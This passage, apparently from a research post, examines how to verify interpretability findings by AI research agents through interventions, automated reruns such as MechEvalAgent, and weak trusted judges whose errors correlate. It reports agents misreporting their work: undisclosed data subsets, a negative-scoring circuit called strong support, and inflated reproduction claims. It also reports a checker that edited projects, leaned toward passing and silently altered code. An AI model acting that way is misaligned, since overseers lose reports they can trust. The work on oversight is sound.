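A correct prediction about behaviour supports a claim about behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are not about the model's internal computation, but the investigating agent wrote in its report on randomNum that the parameter names "override" Gemma's own mathematical reasoning. Renaming the parameters shows that the names matter, but the error could arise in at least two ways. Gemma might work out the correct upper limit internally, only for the association with "max" to override it. Or the names might prevent Gemma from working out the limit at all. Every row of the table above follows from either account.

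To choose between them, a team has to intervene inside the model. It could start by running both versions of the prompt and recording Gemma's preference for the wrong limit, 9, over the right one, 11, at the point where it states the range. It would then patch one component at a time:

- If a head carries the misleading association, replacing its output in the max/min run with its output from the a/b run should reduce the preference for 9.
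- The reverse patch, from the max/min run into the a/b run, should bring the error back.
- Patching between two runs with neutral names, such as a/b and c/d, should change very little. If it has a large effect, the patch itself is disturbing the model.

The patches have to be narrow, because replacing every activation at the parameter names in the first layer would amount to renaming the parameters, which the team has already tried.

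These patches could locate the association, but they wouldn't show whether it overrides a finished calculation, because a patch from the a/b run might itself supply the right answer. The team could instead replace the head's output with its average over many unrelated prompts. If Gemma then answers 11, it must have been able to work out the limit despite the names. If it stops answering 9 but still doesn't answer 11, that would be evidence against the "override" account. Swapping the weights of two heads, as Haklay and colleagues did, wouldn't help, since it shows only whether the heads are interchangeable.

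The results of interventions can be ambiguous too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study how Opus 4.6 completes a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". They edited the NLA text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, but adding anything related to mice might make "mouse" more likely. Replacing the activation outright did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

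A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit named neither an odd number nor a particular answer, so the result is harder to explain as a word becoming more likely. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

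Feature labels need a similar test when they describe what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To calculate their intervention score, they strengthen the feature while the model writes and measure whether the new text raises the probability that a scorer assigns to the label. Scores have to be compared at equal intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word, and almost any feature would then be easy to label.

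It makes sense to run the prompt edits first, because they take little effort and don't require access to the model's internals. If the predicted change in behaviour doesn't occur, the team can reject the explanation without searching for a mechanism.

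## Running the agent's experiments again

An agent can propose a sound explanation and still misreport its own experiments. The code may not do what the report describes, or the conclusion may not follow from the numbers. To find such errors, a team has to check the agent's files and rerun its experiments. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent to do this for interpretability research. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, so its record also gives some idea of how far a team can rely on an automated checker.

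### Coherence, reproducibility and generalisation

MechEvalAgent takes the package of files that the research agent hands over and answers about 20 yes-or-no questions about it.

Some questions concern coherence, meaning whether the parts of the project agree. The conclusions must match the recorded results, and the code must carry out every step of the plan. The effects must be large enough to matter, and the main results need error bars or a statistical test. The plan must also fit the instructions people originally gave the research agent.

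To check reproducibility, one agent runs the code block by block, looking for crashes and functions that don't compute what they should. Another agent, the replicator, repeats the experiment in a fresh session and writes its own report. A third agent compares the two reports. The numbers must agree within 5 percent, and the conclusions must match.

The generalisation check tests whether the finding holds for a new model and on new data. If the project proposes a new method, the method also has to work on a similar task. The check is lenient because the agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough. In some cases it confirmed only that the early layers of another model did a similar job, which the human experts considered too weak.

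### Hiding the expected answer

The replicator doesn't see the original report, since it could copy the results or work backwards from them.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) measured how access to the original paper affects agents' attempts to reproduce its results. Two coding agents received the data and code behind 54 papers and attempted 221 tasks. In ten of the tasks, essential data or code was missing, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Without the paper, both agents gave that answer every time. With the paper, Claude Code gave it 63.3 percent of the time and Codex 90 percent, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the text. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the drop precisely. Over all 221 tasks, access to the paper slightly raised Claude Code's accuracy, from 93.4 to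 94.5 percent, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

Withholding the report from the replicator doesn't help if the result is still in another file. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 tasks in a benchmark where agents rerun published code allowed shortcuts such as reading a stored result. Notebooks save their output next to the code, so a team should clear that output before the replicator starts. The replicator can still see the original agent's hypothesis, which is in the plan, but not the result.

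### Results on 30 projects

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, a research agent had repeated a known study, such as the one on the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from human researchers. Three of the paper's authors answered the same questions and reran the experiments, with one author assigned to each project.

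| Type of project | Agreement with the human expert | Human time per project | MechEvalAgent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeating a known study | 86.4% | 1.0 hour | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Agent on an open question | 80.5% | 2.3 hours | Usually under 30 minutes |
| Human-written repository | 80.5% | 3.35 hours | About 1 hour |

The human experts took 2.2 hours on average. More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had a coherence failure. The first figure overstates the problem, because a single crashed block of code counts as a failure and the research agents often fixed such errors in the next block.

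Agreement above 80 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. The experts found 87 failures among roughly 600 answers (about 20 questions for each of 30 projects). If each failure corresponds to one question, a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 85 percent of the time (1 − 87/600).

The individual failures are more informative. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts reported, or 77 percent, and 51 that they did not. Some of the 51 probably have little to do with whether a finding is right. On the question about redundant code, the two agreed in only 30 to 40 percent of projects, mostly because MechEvalAgent objected to repeated blocks that the experts accepted. Others were real discoveries. In one project, it found that disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, which contradicts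 the claim that the circuit matters. The expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

The experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a set of multilingual tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone. People are still good at this kind of work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help did not make human teams better at assessing whether social-science results could be reproduced, and that teams led by AI did worse.

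To find out whether running the code was worthwhile, Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent. One read only the report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45 percent on average, worse than a coin toss. Both versions gave too many projects failing marks.

Reviewers who read only the text can also make the opposite mistake and miss false claims. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 numerical claims in 144 papers written largely by AI. The agent confirmed half of the claims, could not settle 28.8 percent, and found that the other 21.2 percent did not match the code, the data or the results. The paper calls all of these mismatches fabrications, though the term also covers honest bugs. AI reviewers that relied mainly on the text had missed more than 85 percent of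 the fabrications in a set of conference submissions. The difference may come from the review format, since a checker with a checklist must give a verdict even on code it can't run, while an ordinary reviewer can leave that code unmentioned.

Human experts reviewed the 144 fabrications that Claude Code reported in 30 of these papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6 percent. Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications it missed. Codex raised more false alarms on the same papers, but the experts confirmed 270 of its detections, so Claude Code must have missed many.

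### An undisclosed subset and an unsupported conclusion

In one of the 30 projects, a research agent looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms. It reported a score of 0.66 for how well its circuit tracked the full model. The replicator found a largely overlapping circuit but got 0.72, and the gap of more than 8 percent appeared in all three evaluation runs. The scores differed because one line of the agent's code limited the calculation to the first 20 examples, while the replicator used the full dataset, as the instructions required. The plan and report did not mention this limit, and the human expert found nothing wrong.

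The omission made the agent's result look slightly worse, so it doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate. It still matters, because another subset could have given a much better score. The replicator found the problem only because it followed the written instructions. Running the agent's code unchanged would have given 0.66 again, since an exact rerun tests whether the code produces the reported number. Testing whether the described experiment produces that number requires rebuilding it from the plan.

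A fixed tolerance of 5 percent suits some of these comparisons better than others. Suppose the effect of patching head 9.9 averages 0.5 over 200 sentences, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the replicator uses the same sentences and the same weights, its average should match almost exactly, and even a small gap needs explaining. If it draws 200 new sentences, the 95 percent margin for the difference between the two averages is

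1.96 × √(1.0²/200 + 1.0²/200) ≈ 0.20

which is 40 percent of the effect. A 5 percent rule would then reject most sound findings. The replicator needs to know how much the result normally varies, but none of the 20 agent-made projects passed the question about error bars and statistical tests. Experiments with a random element also need their seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems for research, found that 83 percent of the systems release code but only 38 percent release seeds and execution traces.

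In the second case, the agent reported "strong" support for an indirect-object circuit that had scored −4.2 percent. The score measures how much the circuit on its own favoured the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the same measure for the full model. A circuit that explained the behaviour should score near 100, and the negative score means that this one slightly favoured the wrong name. The project passed the question about following the plan, because the agent had carried out all five planned steps, but it failed the other four consistency questions. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent based its conclusion on published work it remembered.

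A perfect rerun would have produced −4.2 percent again, so someone had to compare the conclusion with that number to find the error.

Of the 206 claims in the FABSCORE study whose reported result was wrong, 85.9 percent conflicted with logs or other files already in the repository, and only 10.2 percent conflicted with a fresh run. A team should therefore compare the report with the log before rerunning the experiment, and an ordinary program can do this when both results are numbers. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, a programmed check matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that judged from the record matched them on 95.

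### Faults of the checker

File restrictions and version control address MechEvalAgent's early tendency to edit the projects it was judging, but its other faults are harder to block. It tended to interpret ambiguous questions in the way that allowed a pass, and it sometimes played down negative evidence. When told to copy and rerun the exact code, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without saying so.

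A checker can also gather the right evidence and then give the wrong verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied language models that judge other agents' work and can run code or query databases to check it. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Their verdicts changed more often in longer runs, so more investigation did not protect them.

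Adding one line that told the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent. It also lowered the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30 to 12 percent. It is simpler to keep such notes from the checker, including verdicts from earlier checkers and the agent's verdicts on its own work. An interpretability agent's report often contains a verdict of this second kind, such as "we validated this circuit."

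The replicator may also fail to reproduce a correct result. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce the central results of 100 machine-learning papers. The best success rate was 41 percent on papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and 15 percent on papers without code. Many failures came from the agents' own mistakes. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment.

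These agents did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and stronger agents do much better on easier material. The best agent that Nadgir and colleagues tested reproduced all 39 results when the published code was known to work. But in a related test, agents' stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones.

The agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 successful reproductions, but an independent audit of their logs and outputs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 when the audit confirmed 10, and another claimed 19 when the audit confirmed 27. A team therefore can't accept either the original agent's or the replicating agent's statement that a result held up. The separate program that logs the first experiment should log the rerun too.

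When a careful rerun disagrees with the original, it may still be unclear which is wrong. In 76 of the RECLAIM runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published number, and Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper was responsible. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger exercise in which participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers, and independent teams got conflicting results for 242 of them. A failed replication is a reason to look for the cause, as Bai and colleagues did with the 20 examples, before rejecting the finding.

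### Requiring three passes

Bai and colleagues run every evaluation three times and count an answer as passing only if it passes all three. This gives less protection if the runs make the same mistakes.

Suppose a single run wrongly passes 30 percent of bad findings. This is its false-acceptance rate. If the three runs err independently, the share of bad findings that pass all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

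If all three runs are wrong about the same findings, it is still 30 percent. Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the wrong passes come from a weakness that misleads every run, such as an ambiguous question. Then 15 percent of bad findings always pass, and each run passes the rest with a probability of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The combined rate is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.18³ ≈ 15.5 percent

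Further runs could never bring this below 15 percent.

On most questions, the three runs gave the same answer more than 90 percent of the time. This could mean either that the answers were clear or that the runs shared blind spots. Shared blind spots are likely, because all three runs used the same model and questions. In agent-made projects, the replicator is also a fresh session of the model that did the research, so the original work and the replication could share an error, such as a misunderstanding of how patching works. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

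Giving the runs different jobs should help more. One run can execute the agent's code unchanged, and another can use new code written from the plan. A bug in the agent's patching function would affect the first run but not necessarily the second. Writing new code from the plan is often feasible. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents reproduced many social-science results from the text and data without seeing the original code.

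Requiring three passes also rejects more good findings. If a single run passes 90 percent of them, only 73 percent will pass all three independent runs (0.9³). When Bai and colleagues counted a failure only if at least two runs reported it, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4 percent. Requiring three passes still makes sense for an untrusted agent if accepting a wrong finding would do more damage than rechecking a correct one. A team can have a person review only the findings on which the runs disagree.

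### A sound experiment on the wrong question

Suppose an agent studies how a model represents sarcasm. It compares activations on 500 sarcastic sentences and 500 sincere ones, finds an attention head that separates them almost perfectly, and reports that it has found a sarcasm detector. But most of the sarcastic sentences end with an exclamation mark, and the head responds to exclamation marks. Rerunning the experiment doesn't reveal the mistake, because the code works, the reported numbers are correct, and every rerun produces the same result.

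MechEvalAgent could pass this project on every question. The conclusion appears to match the results, and the generalisation check might also succeed if the new sentences came from the same source. Rebuilding the experiment from the plan would not reveal the error, because the plan specifies the flawed comparison. Someone could find the error by removing the exclamation marks and measuring the head again, but they would first have to suspect that punctuation was the cause.

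## Asking a weaker trusted model to judge a finding

A reader who knew about badly built datasets might suspect the exclamation marks before anyone ran another experiment. Few teams have enough such readers, so the obvious substitute is another language model. This judge should be a trusted model, because using a second copy of the untrusted backbone would mean relying on the same model twice. The trusted model will usually be weaker than the agent whose work it judges.

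This arrangement depends on findings being easier to check than to make. That is clearly true of some problems, such as factoring, where anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding them may take years. Some interpretability findings are similar. An agent might test all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small before it reports that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name, but a judge needs only a few patching results to check that claim. The sarcasm detector finding is harder to check because, to reject it, the judge has to think of a rival explanation that the agent missed, which is much the same work as doing the research.

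### What the judge has to work with

How hard the judge's task is depends on what the team asks it to do. A judge that reads only the report has only the evidence the agent selected. A report on the sarcasm detector would describe the near-perfect separation and perhaps quote a few sentences, and its argument would be consistent. The version of MechEvalAgent that read only reports agreed with human experts less than half the time.

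Judging a rerun is easier because the numbers come from a program that the agent doesn't control. A weak model can tell that a score of −4.2 percent isn't "strong" support for a circuit if it's told what the score measures.

A narrow question can be even easier to answer. For example, a weak model could check whether the sarcastic and sincere sentences differ in punctuation by counting the marks or writing a short program to count them. The hard part is then choosing the question, which the team shouldn't leave to the agent.

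frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that tasks with an easily verified number at the end, such as auditing games, suit even potentially untrusted models. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose their tasks on similar grounds, so that a benchmark would decide whether a fix worked and no fallible human would have to. Most interpretability findings combine a measurement of this kind with an interpretation that somebody has to judge.

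### Stronger agents make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how a judge's accuracy depends on the model it is judging. They had 15 language models solve problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary-language reasoning, and used the same models as judges. Each judge read solutions by every model, including the reasoning, and decided whether each was right without seeing the correct answer. Where possible, half of the solutions to each problem were right.

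Judges accepted most correct solutions, and slightly more of them when a strong model had written them. Their ability to reject wrong solutions varied much more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' errors did not simply come from a harder set of problems.

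The difference seems to be in the kind of mistake the models make. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger solvers. A weak interpretability agent might similarly give a head's effect as 0.5 in one paragraph and 0.05 in the next. A strong one could write a consistent account of a supposed sarcasm detector that actually responds to exclamation marks.

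Judges also rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39.1 percent of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. A new finding is likely to be a hard problem for a weak judge, which may reject it because its own answer is wrong.

A stronger judge often helps only a little. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more of them were also better judges. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), and in the other two subjects it hardly improved with the judge's ability. When strong models wrote the solutions, screening them with GPT-4o raised the share of right answers by at most about ten points, not much more than screening with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

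Those models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, although Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter judge. All the errors were unintentional, and deliberate ones may be harder to catch.

### How many wrong findings get through

A judge's value depends on how it treats right and wrong findings, and on how many are wrong to begin with. Let w be the share of findings that are wrong, f the false-acceptance rate and t the true-acceptance rate. Then

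wrong share of accepted findings = w·f / (w·f + (1 − w)·t)

Suppose an agent submits 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones.

| Wrong findings rejected | Wrong findings accepted | Right findings accepted | Wrong share of accepted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| 30% | 14 | 72 | 16% |
| 17% | 16.6 | 72 | 19% |
| 10% | 18 | 72 | 20% |

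In the last row, the judge accepts right and wrong findings at the same rate, so its approval doesn't indicate whether a finding is right. A judge that rejects 17 percent of wrong findings, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the strong solver, is barely better. The team also has to guess w. If 40 of the 100 findings are wrong, even the judge in the top row leaves 23 percent of the accepted findings wrong.

A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, which partly offsets the judge's difficulty in catching them. Suppose it gets only 10 findings wrong, and the judge rejects 17 percent of those. The accepted set then contains 8.3 wrong findings out of 89.3, or 9 percent. For the weaker agent in the top row, 10 percent of accepted findings are wrong, although it made twice as many mistakes. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when GPT-4o screened solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. With screening,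 the accuracy gap between a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 9-billion-parameter version shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points.

A team that can use either agent therefore has some reason to pick the weaker one, whose mistakes its judge can recognise. However, the stronger agent also produces more correct findings, some of which the weaker agent may be unable to make.

### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

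A judge can fail even on a question within its ability if it has learned the same wrong answer as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair from Google and Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

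They then used some models' answers to grade the other models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. It will give a perfect model a score of 80, because it marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong. A less accurate model that repeats all 20 of the judge's mistakes and gets the rest right will score 100. The real judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones.

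A weak judge could therefore penalise an interpretability agent for correcting the literature. A judge that has learned to call head 24.5 in LLaMA-7B a "value fetcher" may reject a more accurate description. Zhou and colleagues' judges, which did have the solvers' reasoning, rarely rejected right answers from strong solvers. Giving the judge the agent's argument seems to protect good findings, but it also helps bad findings that are argued fluently.

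*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar bias when judges read free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent, so the judge overrated both and ranked the less accurate model higher. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable.

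A judge of a different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. Both kinds of judge evaluated about 5,000 decisions with human labels, on material such as essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50.3 percent if their errors had been independent. Some of this agreement could reflect conventions that the human raters never wrote down, since most of the criteria were graded scales. Even so, a team that used the second judge as an independent check would have learned very little from it.

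Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact cost of such overlap. If two checks have false-acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on wrong findings, the chance that both accept a wrong finding is

f₁f₂ + ρ·√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂))

If two checks each accept 40 percent of wrong findings and their errors are independent, both accept the same wrong finding 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 28 percent (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28). If they always err together, it is 40 percent, and the second check catches no wrong findings that the first one missed.

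Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation on simple true-or-false claims with 15 open models. They found an average of 0.25 for the models' answers after correcting for a tendency to say yes. They warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges text written by another, as it would when judging an agent's report.

### What happens when models judge research

Research questions often lack the agreed answers that exam questions have. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment before anyone runs it. They extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results, from 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to a conference. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as labels and dropped papers with middling scores or too much disagreement between reviewers.

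Twelve models judged the proposals with a standard prompt, and again with a strict one that told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column below shows the result of the formula for accepted findings for a batch in which 20 percent of proposals are unsound.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Unsound share of accepted proposals |
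|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | Nothing accepted |

On average, judges given the strict prompt rejected most of the sound proposals, and 12 percent of the proposals they accepted were still unsound. The prompt that improved Opus made GPT-5.4 useless as a judge, so a team has to calibrate each judge on examples with known answers.

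The reviewers had seen the finished papers and may have marked down some proposals for faults in the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't fully explain the models' apparent leniency.

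Recognising which of two plausible projects is better seems harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of model-written AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time.

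The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels, and the lowest score was about 41 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of individual models is unreliable. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

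Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, although the models had been instructed not to. Baig and colleagues found this reasoning behind 42 percent of predictions when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs. A model judging an interpretability report could make the same mistake, because the sarcasm report gives a direct and satisfying answer to the question the agent was asked.

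The labels in *TASTE* record researchers' preferences, and nobody has run the proposed projects to see which would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong version estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter also objected that the models had no web search and wrote little before answering. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting, but it didn't reliably help the other models.

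Models do much better when experiments can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended research problems, and a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). A poor score on *TASTE* therefore doesn't show that a model is poor at research. Letting the judge run tests may also help, although a weaker trusted model may not use them as well as Opus 5.5, which is a frontier model.

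Judging a finding is like judging a proposal when the fault lies in the design. *SoundnessBench* tests judgements of whether an experiment could support its conclusion, and the sarcasm experiment could not. Once there are results, a judge can compare the claim with the log, look at exceptions and ask for a rerun, so it should do better than a judge of proposals. But it also reads a confident conclusion and an impressive number, which the proposals lacked, and these may make it more lenient. *TASTE* is a more distant comparison, because a claim about head 9.9 can be true whether or not researchers find it interesting. It is closest to judgements such as whether 42 percent is enough to call something a "previous-token head".

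### Ways to improve a weak judge

Using models from different companies is the simplest remedy, but it helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple probe to read each model's verdict from its activations, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another type of probe.

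By the formula, if two judges each accept 40 percent of wrong findings, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of wrong findings that both accept from 24.6 to 22.2 percent. Reducing each judge's own rate from 40 to 35 percent at the original correlation lowers that share to 20.4 percent. A team should therefore choose judges mainly for their accuracy on the kind of finding it produces. This limits its options, because the most accurate models are often the ones it has least reason to trust.

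Another option is to break a finding into smaller questions, but this may not be enough if the judge only reads the material. Rao and Callison-Burch had language models judge by reading alone, first one criterion at a time and then a whole list at once, and reached the same conclusions both ways, including that the judges shared their errors. Breaking up a finding should be more useful when it produces questions that a measurement can answer, such as whether the head still separates the sentences without their punctuation. A finding can still be wrong when every part passes. The agent with the −4.2 percent circuit had completed every step of its plan, so a judge that checked only the steps would have passed it.

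The team can expose a judge's errors without known answers by asking separately whether head 9.9 raises the probability of the recipient's name and whether it lowers it. A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues prove that two judges share an error at least as often as they both accept both claims. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The test reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. The test therefore reveals least about judges that are consistent but wrong, so a low count doesn't guarantee accuracy.

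In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The opponent does the harder job of finding flaws. If it points out the exclamation marks, even a weak judge can understand the objection and ask for a test. But as Gorbett and colleagues note, debate relies on the check remaining informative when the model being checked is wrong. If both debaters have the same blind spot, neither will mention the exclamation marks. An opponent could also get good findings rejected by raising many plausible but false objections, so the judge should be able to have an objection tested.

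The human discussions behind *TASTE* offer a loose comparison. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with other researchers was 53 percent before discussion and 49 percent after it, but 68 percent among the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards. Discussion helped to identify a minority of reliable judgements, but keeping every revised judgement would not have improved agreement.

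People can also review only the findings that two judges disagree on. Suppose 20 of 100 findings are wrong, and each judge accepts 90 percent of the correct findings and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The team accepts a finding if both judges accept it, and a person who is always right settles the disagreements.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings sent to the person | 24 | 12 |
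| Right findings accepted without review | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| Right findings accepted after review | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Wrong findings accepted | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Wrong share of all accepted findings | 3.9% | 6.9% |

The person recovers many correct findings that one judge rejected, but never sees the wrong ones that both accepted. Correlation between the judges makes this harder to notice, because it halves the person's workload while letting more errors through. If the judges rarely disagree, the agent's work could be good, or the judges could share its mistakes. Sending uncertain cases to a second model is no substitute for the person. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, passing Jev's uncertain decisions to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cut-off.

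Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on findings that both judges accepted. A random sample is the safest choice because it lets the team estimate how many wrong findings remain. To find more errors for the same effort, the team can add the findings that look most suspicious. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the judges' activations to find shared errors. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64 to 66 percent of the time on new datasets.

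Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a cheaper method that needs no training. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the score is

surprise = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token))

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer and p is the probability that the second model gave each one. On a set of general-knowledge questions, this score ranked a wrong answer above a right one 73 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be larger, only different. But these were short answers from small models, and the wording of a long research report would affect the score too. A correct finding that overturns a published explanation would also surprise the second model, so a high score is a reason for a person to read the finding and shouldn't count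 as evidence against it.

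## Reading the record of the agent's work

A judge who sees only the finished finding can't tell how many attempts came before it. Suppose the agent that reported the sarcasm detector had also tested that attention head on a second set of sentences, where the head did no better than chance, and had left that run out of its report. The judge couldn't detect the omission from the report alone, but the transcript (the full record of the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results) would contain the failed run.

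Transcripts are usually too long for a person to read in full. One circuit-explaining agent needed about 14 tool calls per component, and at that rate a study of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small would take about 2,000 calls. A trusted model can read everything first and pass the suspicious passages to a person.

### What the trusted model looks for

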